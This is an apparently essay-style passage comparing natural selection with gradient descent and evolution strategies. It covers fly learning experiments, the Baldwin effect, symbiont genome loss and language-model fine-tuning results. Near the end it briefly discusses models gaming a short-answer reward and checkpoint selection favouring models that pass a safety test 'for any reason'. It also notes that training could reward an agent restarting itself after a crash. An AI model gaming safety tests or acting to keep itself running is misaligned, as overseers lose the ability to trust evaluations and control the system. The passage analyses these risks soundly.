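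Flexibility has a further advantage when a whole generation faces the same conditions, because growth factors multiply across generations. Suppose a lineage with a fixed response goes through alternating good and bad generations, multiplying by 1.6 in the good ones and 0.6 in the bad ones. Its average growth factor is 1.1, but it shrinks by 4% every two generations, since 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. A flexible lineage that multiplies by 1.05 every generation grows by about 10% over the same period.

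Organisms can also adapt to an unpredictable world without behaving more flexibly. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* describes an experiment on fruit flies in which predictable changes favoured better survival at high temperatures, while unpredictable ones favoured different patterns of reproduction. In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, Turner, Morgan and Griffiths contrast the environmental complexity thesis with signal detection theory, which holds that cognition exploits regularities through built-in biases. For example, an animal that runs from every rustle wastes energy, but where predators are common it may outlive one that stops to check.

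### Breeding flies that learn

Rats readily learn to avoid a sweet drink that makes them sick, but not one that comes with an electric shock to the feet. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested whether selection could produce this unevenness. They kept fruit flies for 40 generations in conditions where odour and colour differed in how reliably they predicted the consequences of a choice. Dunlap's university reported that some populations evolved to learn about odour better than colour, and others the reverse, as the researchers' model had predicted (UMSL, 2014). In an earlier 30-generation experiment, Dunlap and Stephens had found that some patterns of environmental change favour learning while others select against it.

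*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes experiments by Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki in which flies could leave more offspring by learning where to lay their eggs. In each generation, 150 flies from each of eight populations spent three hours with two egg-laying surfaces, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. One of the surfaces also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The flies then had fresh surfaces without quinine for six hours. The researchers bred the next generation from eggs laid in the last three hours on the juice that had not contained quinine earlier. They switched which juice contained quinine every generation, so a fixed preference for one juice was right only half the time. Eight control populations never encountered quinine.

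From about generation 15, the selected flies clearly tended to avoid the juice that had been bitter. By generation 47, one 45-minute lesson changed where they laid their eggs, while control flies needed a total of 135 or 225 minutes, depending on the juice. With long enough lessons, the controls caught up. The selected flies also remembered for longer: their preference was still measurable three hours after a lesson, while the controls' had disappeared within two. The selected flies also learned better about apple and tomato, which had not been used in the selection.

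Mery estimated that by generation 23 the improvement gave the flies a 15% fitness advantage under these conditions. He and Kawecki never chose individual flies for being good learners. A fly could also have left more offspring by laying more eggs on both surfaces, but the number of eggs didn't increase.

Competition for mates may help maintain the ability to learn. The New York Times (2014) reported an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced flies into monogamy, so that males no longer had to compete for females. After a few dozen generations, the males had become worse at learning.

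### The costs of learning

If being good at learning had no disadvantages, it would be hard to explain why wild flies learn so much more slowly than Mery's flies did after 20 generations of selection. To look for a disadvantage, Mery put ten eggs from a selected or control population in a vial with ten eggs from a standard white-eyed strain, then counted the survivors of each eye colour. With plenty of yeast to eat, the good learners competed as well as the controls. With less than half as much yeast, they did worse than the controls. The larvae had nothing to learn in this test, so the good learners were at a disadvantage because of an ability they were not using.

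Using the ability also had a drawback. In another experiment, flies had a lesson every day for 24 days, with which juice was bitter alternating. Good learners gradually laid fewer eggs than flies from the same populations that had no lessons, although the drop was strong in only two of the five populations. Towards the end, the drop was largest in the populations that still learned best. k includes both effects, so it is higher when food is short or the animal has to keep relearning.

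The disadvantage of learning is sometimes harder to find. *What are the costs of learning?* reports that parasitoid wasps selected for fast learning lived as long as unselected wasps and had similar fat reserves and numbers of eggs. But their learning gradually declined once selection stopped, which suggests a small disadvantage that did not show up in these measurements.

Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues selected guppies for brain size. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* explains that they could weigh a brain only by dissection, so they let each pair breed before killing it. They then kept the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. They started with 75 pairs in each of three replicates and produced three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones. By the fourth generation, relative brain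 size differed by 13.6%, according to *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*.

Any change in learning here would be a correlated trait, and the evidence for one is mixed. Large-brained females did better in a learning task. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that this showed an effect of brain size on learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended that interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males learned the route through a maze to a female faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports no such link in a test where the rewarded choice kept reversing.

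The large-brained guppies tended to have fewer offspring. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that, in a test with predators, brain size affected survival in females but not in males. So a bigger brain might be worth having for a female in a dangerous stream, but not in a safe one.

Quick learning can even be associated with a shorter life. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants slow to reverse a learned association survived longer after release into the wild. This is only a correlation, but it fits Stephens's analysis if what the birds first learned usually stayed true.

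### The Baldwin effect

Learning can also affect which behaviours become innate. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and two others suggested that learning could guide evolution without offspring inheriting what their parents had learned. Animals that learn a useful behaviour survive, and selection then favours descendants that need to learn less of it. This is now called the Baldwin effect.

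Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated it in 1987. Each of their 1,000 organisms had a network with 20 connections, and each connection could be present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) arrangements was any use, and all the others were equally bad. A gene could fix a connection correctly, fix it wrongly or leave it open to learning. At the start, a quarter of the genes were correct, a quarter were wrong and half were open. During its life, an organism tried up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections and stopped if it found the right arrangement. Its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

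1 + 19n/1000,

where n is the number of tries it had left.

Without learning, a thousand random networks have about a one in 1,000 chance of including the right one, and crossover with a different network would probably break it up. With learning, an organism can succeed only if none of its genes are wrong. The chance of that is 0.75²⁰, so the first generation has about three such organisms. One with ten correct genes and ten open ones has a one in 1,024 chance on each try, and about a 62% chance of success in its lifetime. One with fifteen correct genes and five open ones needs about 32 tries on average and scores 19.4 out of 20. Organisms born closer to the answer find it sooner and leave more offspring, although what they learn never enters their genes.

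In the simulation, the wrong genes disappeared quickly, but many connections stayed open. Reducing the number of open connections from five to one raises the score by only about 3%, so there is little selection to genetically fix the last few.

Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem in which learning was almost certain to help. Learning can also slow evolution, because animals that can all learn the right behaviour perform alike whatever their genes, and selection has less to act on. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The effect of learning on experimental evolution of resource preference*, tested both possibilities in flies that initially laid 58% of their eggs on orange and 42% on pineapple. The researchers bred some populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple. They first trained half of each group by adding quinine to the juice those flies were supposed to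 avoid.

| Juice favoured by selection | Share of eggs laid on it at the start | After 23 generations, no lessons | After 23 generations, with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 58% | 72% | Lower than without lessons |
| Pineapple | 42% | 47% | About 55% |

These are the flies' innate preferences, measured without training. Learning slowed the change towards orange, which the flies already preferred, and sped up the change towards pineapple. Mery explains that a fly with a strong preference for the wrong juice rarely tries the other, so it has little chance to learn. A slight innate shift towards the right juice gives it more chances, and learning magnifies the difference. If the fly already prefers the right juice, learning adds little and evens out the differences between flies.

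The results don't fit this explanation perfectly. The difference between the orange populations was no longer statistically clear at generation 46. The pineapple populations that had lessons also responded most strongly when taught to avoid pineapple, although their ancestors' lessons had always been about orange.

Learning improved in this experiment even though the best juice for each population never changed. Learning could still help because q in the earlier formula was still far below 1 after 23 generations, so the result is consistent with the rule that constant conditions favour fixed responses.

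### Losing the ability to live alone

Parasites show how far selection can reduce autonomy. *Sacculina*, a relative of the barnacles, begins life as a swimming larva with legs. The female finds a crab, enters its body and grows into a network of root-like threads that absorb food. The adult has no legs or gut. The crab carries her and supplies digested food, so growing legs or a gut would use energy without helping her. The larva has kept its legs and its ability to swim because it has to find a crab.

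Bacteria that live permanently inside insect cells have lost even more. Many of them make nutrients that the insect's diet lacks, and the insect supplies nearly everything else. Their genomes are tiny compared with that of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that can also live by itself on sugar and simple salts:

| Bacterium | Where it lives | Approximate genome size (base pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* (laboratory strain) | In guts or on its own | 4,600,000 |
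| *Buchnera* | In the cells of aphids | 640,000 |
| *Carsonella* | In the cells of psyllids, small sap-sucking insects | 160,000 |
| *Nasuia* | In the cells of leafhoppers | 112,000 |

Selection may not have favoured all these losses. If the host supplies an amino acid, a mutation that breaks the bacterium's gene for making it does no harm, so selection no longer removes the mutation. Only a small sample of bacteria passes from mother to offspring, so even slightly harmful mutations can spread by drift. Bacterial mutations also delete DNA more often than they add it. A lineage can therefore become completely dependent on its host even if dependence was never an advantage.

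In their 2012 Black Queen hypothesis, Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser described a case where selection does favour losing a useful function. The name comes from the card game Hearts, in which players usually try to avoid the queen of spades. Some useful functions are "leaky", meaning they also benefit neighbours. For example, hydrogen peroxide in seawater damages cells, and a microbe that breaks it down makes the water safer for others too. *Prochlorococcus*, one of the most abundant organisms in the ocean, lacks the usual enzyme for this and relies on its neighbours.

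Suppose making the enzyme slows a cell's growth by 2%. While enough neighbours make it, cells that have lost the gene grow about 2% faster and spread. When too few make it, peroxide builds up, and the cells that still make it do better because they remove the peroxide inside themselves first. Selection then keeps both types, so some cells can still remove peroxide without help. Unlike a parasite, a dependent cell need not take anything its neighbour would otherwise have kept.

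### Becoming part of a larger individual

Living things that come to depend on one another can also form a new individual. Biologists call such events major transitions, and examples include the origin of complex cells, many-celled bodies and insect colonies. Units that once copied themselves independently afterwards "can replicate only as part of a larger whole", as John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry put it (quoted in Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015, *Evolutionary Connectionism*). Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria, but a human mitochondrion now has only about 16,600 base pairs of DNA and depends on the cell's nucleus for most of its proteins.

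Selection can build up the larger unit only if something limits competition among its parts. Most animals begin as one fertilised egg, so the cells of a body are genetically almost identical. In the Price equation, the covariance between a cell's genes and its reproduction is then close to zero within the body, while bodies still differ from one another. Most animals also set aside a line of cells for making eggs and sperm, so a liver cell can divide, but its descendants die with the body. New mutations can restart the competition, as they do in cancer.

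Relatedness plays a similar part in insect colonies. A termite's offspring and its full siblings each have a one in two chance of carrying a copy of any particular gene it has. Suppose a gene makes a termite help its parents, so that it has two fewer offspring but the parents raise three more. On average, the gene loses one copy and gains one and a half, so it spreads. Selection can therefore favour an insect that never breeds.

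A honeybee worker has considerable behavioural autonomy. It finds flowers kilometres away, navigates home and adjusts its work to the hive's needs. But it rarely reproduces. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which would develop into males, but other workers usually eat them. The colony reproduces when a queen leaves with a swarm of workers. The colony also keeps its brood warm, which takes thousands of bees and which no single bee could do.

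So a colony can become more autonomous while each bee becomes less so. Something similar happens with cells. The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea counted the kinds of internal parts in cells and found fewer in the cells of multicellular organisms than in free-living single-celled organisms such as amoebae. An amoeba has to move, feed and digest by itself, while a skin cell can leave most of that to other cells.

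The philosopher Samir Okasha asked in a 2018 book when calling an organism an agent with goals is more than a metaphor. His main condition is "unity of purpose", meaning that the organism's traits work together towards one overall goal, such as survival and reproduction. A wolf's legs, teeth and sense of smell all help it catch prey. If a body's parts evolved to work against one another, we could not attribute a single goal to the whole organism.

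Real organisms meet this condition imperfectly. Some male mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t-haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it. As a result, more than 90% of these males' offspring inherit it, instead of the usual half. It spreads even though mice with two copies typically die or are sterile. The rest of the mouse's genome doesn't benefit from this, and genes that suppress the effect would have an advantage. The mouse is still agent-like in most respects, because such conflicts are the exception.

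Okasha's condition explains why the major transitions matter for agency. When cells can no longer compete freely inside a body, selection shapes them to serve the body's reproduction, and it makes sense to ask what the whole animal is trying to do. The condition requires little behaviour, so an oak tree can meet it. Okasha is more sceptical of describing natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among organisms.

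### Whether autonomy has increased over time

In 2014 the biologist Bernd Rosslenbroich argued that the large-scale history of life shows a rise in autonomy. He meant that organisms came to regulate themselves more, so their surroundings affected them less directly, and that their behaviour became more flexible. His examples include protective skins, internal body fluids, constant body temperature and larger brains. A mouse, for instance, can be active on a cold night that would leave a lizard sluggish.

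Stephen Jay Gould gave a different explanation for trends of this kind in 1996. If life begins near the lowest possible level of complexity, it can only spread upwards, even if no lineage is more likely to gain complexity than to lose it. Suppose 16 lineages start at level 0. In each period, half the lineages at every level move up one and half move down one, except that those at level 0 stay there instead of moving down. After four periods, the expected numbers are:

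| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineages | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The average has risen from 0 to about 1.2 and the maximum to 4, but level 0 is still the most common. Gould thought life as a whole looked like this, with bacteria still dominant.

McShea calls such a trend passive. In a driven trend, lineages are more likely to go up than down wherever they start. He proposed several ways to tell the two apart. One is to check whether the minimum rises, as it should if a strong drive affects all lineages. Another is to compare ancestors with descendants in groups that began well above the minimum. John Alroy did this for the body size of North American fossil mammals and found that new species were on average about 9% larger than older ones in the same genus, which suggests a driven trend. McShea found no comparable bias towards complexity in the backbones of mammals.

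The minimum level of autonomy has, if anything, fallen, since *Nasuia* descends from bacteria that could live outside an insect. This is evidence against a strong upward drive in every lineage, but a weaker drive, or one limited to certain groups, remains possible. The innovations Rosslenbroich describes show that the maximum has risen. Both explanations predict this rise, so choosing between them would require counting gains and losses of autonomy in groups far from the minimum.

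Such a count would be difficult because autonomy does not lie on one scale. *E. coli* can make all 20 of the amino acids in its proteins from sugar and simple salts, while a person depends on food from other organisms for nine of them. But a person can stay warm in freezing weather and plan for next winter, so they are better protected from their surroundings and behave more flexibly.

A weaker claim may survive these objections. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, warns against imagining the evolution of cognition as a ladder, but asks whether some especially important inventions might have a natural order. Nervous systems had to come before brains, for example. Such an order restricts the routes by which a lineage can gain an ability, but doesn't make gains more likely than losses. Watson and colleagues describe a similar open question, whether the major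 transitions result from systematic pressure towards larger units or are a collection of independent accidents.

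## How gradient descent resembles selection and how it differs

Mery's fruit flies became better learners because some of them left more offspring than others. Developers train nearly all neural networks by gradient descent, which makes small changes to one network and copies nothing. The two processes still share some mathematics, most clearly in modern versions of the evolution strategies that Rechenberg and Schwefel began in the 1960s. These score a population of slightly altered copies, like other evolutionary algorithms, but use the scores to estimate the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. (Gradient descent reduces an error. Climbing a score is the same procedure with the sign reversed.)

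### Estimating a slope from scores

Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and its score is F(x) = −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3. The model is at x = 0, and the program can measure scores but does not have the formula. The program tests two altered copies, at 0.1 and −0.1, which score −8.41 and −9.61. The scores differ by 1.2 over a distance of 0.2, so the estimated slope is 6. The true slope is −2(x − 3), which is also 6 at x = 0.

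In general the program draws its perturbations at random. Let ε be a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let σ set the size of the perturbations. The average score of the altered copies is

F_σ(x) = E[F(x + σε)],

where E means the average over all values of ε. To find the slope of this average, think of it as a sum over all the positions y where a copy might land, each weighted by the chance of landing there. When x changes, the score F(y) at each position stays the same and only the weights change. The slope of each weight is the weight itself times (y − x)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Therefore

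dF_σ/dx = (1/σ) E[F(x + σε) ε].

With many parameters, ε becomes a list of random numbers, one for each, and the formula is the same. The program estimates the average from N copies and takes a small step:

θ ← θ + α · (1/Nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here θ stands for all the parameters and α for the step size.

In the example, σ is 0.1 and the two values of ε are 1 and −1. Multiplying each score by its ε and averaging gives (−8.41 + 9.61)/2 = 0.6, and dividing by σ gives 6. Either copy alone would give a useless estimate, −84.1 or 96.1. Programs therefore usually test perturbations in opposite pairs or subtract the average score before multiplying.

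The formula gives the slope of F_σ, which *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes as a blurred version of F. For the parabola above, blurring lowers every score by σ² and leaves the slopes unchanged. Blurring makes a large difference when the score is pass or fail. Suppose a model passes a test whenever x is above 0, and x is −0.1. The true slope is zero, because a tiny change to x still fails. With σ = 0.1, about 16% of the altered copies pass, and all of these have a higher x than the original, so the estimated slope is about 2.4.

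Blurring also favours settings that tolerate damage. If a narrow peak scores 10 and a broad plateau scores 8, and most perturbations are large enough to leave the peak, perturbed copies score higher on average around the plateau. Evolving programs fill up with junk code for much the same reason.

### Noise and the number of parameters

Each altered copy differs from the original in every parameter but gets only one score. If only one of 100 parameters matters, a copy that scores well has a good change to that parameter and 99 irrelevant changes, and the update includes all 100 changes. Averaging over many copies partly cancels out the irrelevant ones.

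Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate how much remains. If the score rises steadily in one direction, then for every unit the update moves in that direction, it moves about

√((d − 1)/N)

units sideways, where d is the number of parameters. With 100 parameters and 30 copies, this is 1.8. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, it is about 15,000.

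Sideways movement lowers the score only where the score curves downwards. In Dailey and colleagues' approximation, the reduction per step is α²/(2N) times the sum of the curvature over all directions, where N is the number of copies. Suppose the curvature is 1 in 200 directions and zero in the rest. With 30 copies, the reduction is 3.3α², whether the model has a thousand parameters or 7 billion. If all 7 billion directions had a curvature of 1, the reduction would be about 120 million α².

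The difficulty therefore depends on the problem's effective dimension, which can be far smaller than the number of parameters. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a simple predictor that receives every input twice, which doubles the number of parameters without making the task harder. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) cites evidence from Liang and colleagues that the curvature is concentrated in few dimensions when developers fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular task).

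The size of the perturbations matters too. In a model with d parameters, a typical copy lies σ√d from the original, so if σ is fixed, copies are further away in larger models. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the expected update approaches the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can diverge.

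### From video games to language models

Salimans and colleagues, then at OpenAI, revived the method to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated bodies. It suited large numbers of processors because, if they share random seeds, each can reconstruct all the perturbations, so they only have to send one another scores. With 1,440 processors, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes.

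Evolution strategies could match A3C, a reinforcement-learning method of the time, on most Atari games, but needed three to ten times as much data. One-hour runs of evolution strategies used about as much computation as A3C's published one-day runs, and did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

For years afterwards, researchers applied the method only to models with up to a few million parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) then used it to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion. The method needed only 30 altered copies of the model per step, while earlier work on much smaller models had often used 10,000 or more. The main test was Countdown, in which a model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage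 points. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that GEPA was also compared with, raised it by 21.4 points at best from the same number of trials.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the same models and got different results:

| Countdown accuracy | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
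| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

On the Qwen model, GRPO scored nearly four times as high in one laboratory as in the other. That gap is bigger than the one either team found between GRPO and evolution strategies on the same model. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in software, settings or evaluation may explain why the laboratories' results differ. They also tested three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. The evidence supports the claim that evolution strategies can fine-tune a language model, but not that they are generally better at it.

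Abdi and colleagues also tested the Qwen model on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, as they trained it on Countdown. Under evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

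Much of this distance probably comes from the sideways movement. Dailey and colleagues report that Hoy, Wang and Pan could predict the distance to within a few percent by treating training as a random walk whose squared length is proportional to d/N. This random movement resembles genetic drift, which is also faster in small populations. Selection on a score does not preserve abilities that the score does not measure, just as natural selection no longer preserves a gene whose product the host supplies. But Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that evolution strategies do not necessarily cause serious forgetting, even though they confirmed that these methods move parameters much further than GRPO. Abdi and colleagues measured forgetting on only one model, with one test.

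Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies had an advantage over GRPO when they rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained using GRPO with little or no penalty for departing from their original behaviour sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained using evolution strategies had no such penalty and never did this in the runs they report. The researchers suggest that evolution strategies average the scores of neighbouring settings, so an isolated trick scores badly. That explanation would not cover a flaw that many neighbouring settings can exploit, such as the one behind Sims's falling towers.

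### Very large populations and worse offspring

Sarkar and colleagues made large populations practical by simplifying the perturbations. A table of parameters with 4,096 rows and columns has nearly 17 million entries. Their method, EGGROLL, can draw two lists of 4,096 random numbers and fill the table by multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other, instead of drawing a random number for every entry. The average of many such perturbations is far less restricted than any one of them. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, for a table this size, the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the variance of the estimate when the score is locally linear.

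With this method, Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch, using up to 1,048,576 altered copies per step. Its error in predicting text was 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a model of another design trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. But the largest population used about 180 times as much processor time. A population of two did much worse, so the success of 30 copies in fine-tuning does not carry over to training from scratch. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Countdown scored 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time.

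Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. At first, many of the altered copies scored higher than their parent. Partway through training, all 30 copies scored lower than the parent at nearly every step, yet the parent kept improving.

The parabola shows how this can happen. At x = 2.9 the parent scores −0.01. Copies at 3.9 and 1.9 score far worse, at −0.81 and −1.21. But dividing the difference between their scores by the distance between them gives 0.4/2 = 0.2, which is the exact slope at 2.9, and a step of 0.1 uphill reaches the optimum. A program that replaced the parent only with a better copy would reject both and stay at 2.9.

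Smaller perturbations did produce some better copies, but training then made much less progress because noise in the score hid small differences in quality. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 copies, scaling its perturbation down to the size of a normal step. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average of all 30. In that average, low-scoring copies push the parent away from their changes. No copy survives to the next step, however well it scores, so the method is closer to measuring a slope than to survival of the fittest.

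### Selection among action probabilities

One reinforcement-learning update has exactly the form of selection. Suppose a model in some situation chooses action a with probability π(a), and Q(a) is the average score that follows. The program stores a number y(a) for each action in a table and converts these numbers to probabilities with the softmax formula, π(a) = exp(y(a))/Σ exp(y(b)). If Q̄ is the average score over all the actions, the ordinary slope for y(a) is

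π(a)(Q(a) − Q̄).

The factor π(a) makes learning slow for actions that the model rarely chooses. The natural policy gradient removes it by measuring the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. In effect, each y(a) rises by ηQ(a), where η is the step size, and the new probabilities are

π′(a) = π(a) exp(ηQ(a))/Z,

where Z makes them add up to 1. This is the rule by which shares of a population change under selection, qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄, with exp(ηQ(a)) as the fitness. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) relates it to a standard equation in evolutionary game theory. When the steps are very small, it becomes the replicator equation:

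dπ(a)/dt = π(a)(Q(a) − Q̄)

Suppose three actions have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and values of 1, 2 and 3. With η = ln 2, their fitnesses are 2, 4 and 8. Multiplying each probability by its fitness gives 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6. Dividing these by their sum, 3.8, gives new probabilities of about 26%, 32% and 42%.

An action with zero probability stays at zero however valuable it is, just as a type missing from a population stays missing under selection without mutation. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) avoids this by starting with equal probabilities for all actions. A language model gives almost every possible answer some probability, but that probability may be so small that training never samples the answer.

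The exact match requires the natural gradient. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes ordinary gradient training of such a table as a "warped" version of the replicator equation. If a model has two actions with values 1 and 0 and chooses the better one 1% of the time, the logarithm of the odds of choosing it rises at a rate of 1 under the replicator equation but only 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02, under the ordinary gradient. Both eventually favour the better action, but the ordinary gradient starts about 50 times more slowly.

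The match also depends on the table, where changing the number stored for one action in a situation affects only the probabilities in that situation. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so rewarding an action in one can change what the model does in others.

The "population" here is a set of probabilities, not organisms. An action becomes more common because the program raises its probability. It does not carry instructions for copying itself or use resources to stay in the table.

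### Mutation, covariance and the gradient

Some evolutionary searches follow the gradient without estimating it. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) considered a program that makes a small random change to all the parameters of one network. If the change does not increase the error, the program keeps it. If the change increases the error by ΔU, the program keeps it with probability exp(−βΔU), so a larger β makes the program less likely to keep it.

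They proved that when the mutations are very small, this is equivalent to gradient descent plus random noise, with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the program never accepts a worse network, the average movement still points straight down the slope, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. With one parameter, for example, half the mutations improve the network, and the program keeps those and rejects the rest. The average movement per attempt is therefore σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

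This stricter program is close to the (1+1) algorithm but uses real numbers instead of bits. It has no population, so the result covers only the simplest form of neuroevolution. Whitelam and colleagues exclude more complicated schemes, such as those where networks exchange information or mutation changes their wiring. The match with noise-free gradient descent holds only for the average over many runs, and a single run can differ greatly from it.

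The Price equation gives a more general link. Suppose a population's parameters are scattered around their mean in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each member leaves copies in proportion to its score. The selection term is the covariance between score and parameters, divided by the average score. The evolution-strategies formula contains the same covariance, divided by σ². Selection therefore moves the population's mean by

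σ² × (slope of the blurred score)/(average score),

which is a step up the gradient.

This assumes that the parameters vary independently, but traits in living things often do not. A trait that isn't useful can evolve because it is correlated with one that is. For example, if two traits each have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.5, and only the first affects fitness, then the second changes half as much as the first.

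Frank goes further in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), claiming that a single law describes both learning algorithms and natural selection. A shared law lets researchers apply results from one field in the other. But the Price equation is an identity that applies to any process that changes an average, so the fact that both processes fit it does not show that they produce similar things.

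### Where the resemblance ends

Evolution strategies share some features with each of the other two processes:

| | Natural selection | Evolution strategies on a language model | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exists at one time | A population | One model and its temporary copies | One model |
| Source of changes | Blind mutation | Blind perturbations, combined by score | A calculation of what would help |
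| What gets the credit | Whole organisms | Whole copies | Each parameter |
| Recombination | In sexual species | A weighted average of all the copies | None |
| Reproduction and death | Both | The program makes and deletes every copy | Neither |

In a population, the success of one type may depend on how common the others are, as it did for Tierra's parasites. Gradient descent trains a single model, so we can't infer from Tierra that parasitic models will arise within a training run. Behaviours do compete for probability inside the model, but they all depend on the same parameters.

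Because mutations are blind and gradient descent's changes are directed, evolutionary timescales are a poor guide to training time. Testing a mutant gives one score, whereas backpropagation, the usual way of computing the gradient, finds the slopes for all the parameters in one pass through the network and back. Training may therefore need far fewer trials to produce an ability that took natural selection millions of years. But gradient descent still needs a path of small improvements, so a gap like the one in Jump can trap it too.

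Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so useless genes can spread because they sit beside useful ones. In gradient descent, a parameter that has no effect on the error has a slope of zero, so it is not changed. Useless parameter changes therefore need not spread along with useful ones, as hitchhiking genes do. A model can still learn useless habits, however. In reinforcement learning, a single score often covers a whole answer, and Qiu and colleagues note that it is difficult to assign credit to individual words. If a model's correct answers usually begin with an apology, training may reinforce the apology as well, until it includes enough correct answers without one.

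Recombination lets genes compete for places in the offspring, as the t-haplotype does in mice. Gradient descent carries every parameter forward to the next version, so no parameter can end up in more copies than another. Conflict between genes is therefore no reason to expect the same conflict between parts of a network.

Gradient descent's lack of reproduction and death is the difference that matters most for autonomy. Natural selection favours a trait only if it helps its bearers or their relatives survive and reproduce. In gradient descent, each step replaces the current version of the model whether it did well or badly, and no version leaves more successors than another. So a long series of small improvements isn't enough evidence that a model has a drive to survive or reproduce. Training may still produce behaviour that keeps a system running if that behaviour raises the score. For example,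 an agent with a day-long task will score higher if it can restart its own program after a crash.

Natural selection also changes how it works. Watson and colleagues point out that variation, selection and heredity all depend on things that evolve. For example, the way an embryo develops evolves, and it determines what a mutation can do to the body. In ordinary training, the programmer fixes the update rule, so even if natural selection has become better at searching over time, that is not evidence that gradient descent will improve itself during a run.

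Watson and colleagues reverse the comparison by applying theories of learning to evolution. Trained networks often handle examples that were not in their training data, and the way they do so might help explain how past selection could prepare a lineage for conditions it has never met. The conventional view is that natural selection cannot do this.

### Selection steps inside training

Developers also add training steps that select whole candidates. The simplest is best-of-n sampling, the repeated sampling that Gideoni and colleagues compared with evolutionary search. If the program only passes the best answer to a user, the model stays the same and nothing inherits that answer's qualities. If developers also train the model on the best answers, its later answers will tend to resemble them, which is a kind of heredity.

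Developers also choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Sarkar and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model by its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents, the top score is partly due to luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average.

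Choosing between checkpoints can favour traits that gradient descent never rewarded. Suppose developers keep a safety test out of the training data but release whichever checkpoint does best on it. They are then selecting for models that pass the test for any reason, as Ofria did with his Avida programs. This selection is weak when developers choose among only ten checkpoints from one run, but its effects accumulate if they repeat the choice over many runs and build each new model on the last checkpoint chosen.

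Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, comes closest to natural selection. It trains many networks side by side by gradient descent, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate. From time to time, the program replaces a poorly performing network's parameters and settings with copies of a better network's, then alters the settings slightly. The population therefore has variation, heredity and different rates of copying. Unlike the organisms in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the new copies also inherit what their parents learned. But the program does the copying and selects networks using a score that people chose, so the process favours good scores without giving any network reproductive autonomy.

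## What human evolution can predict about trained models

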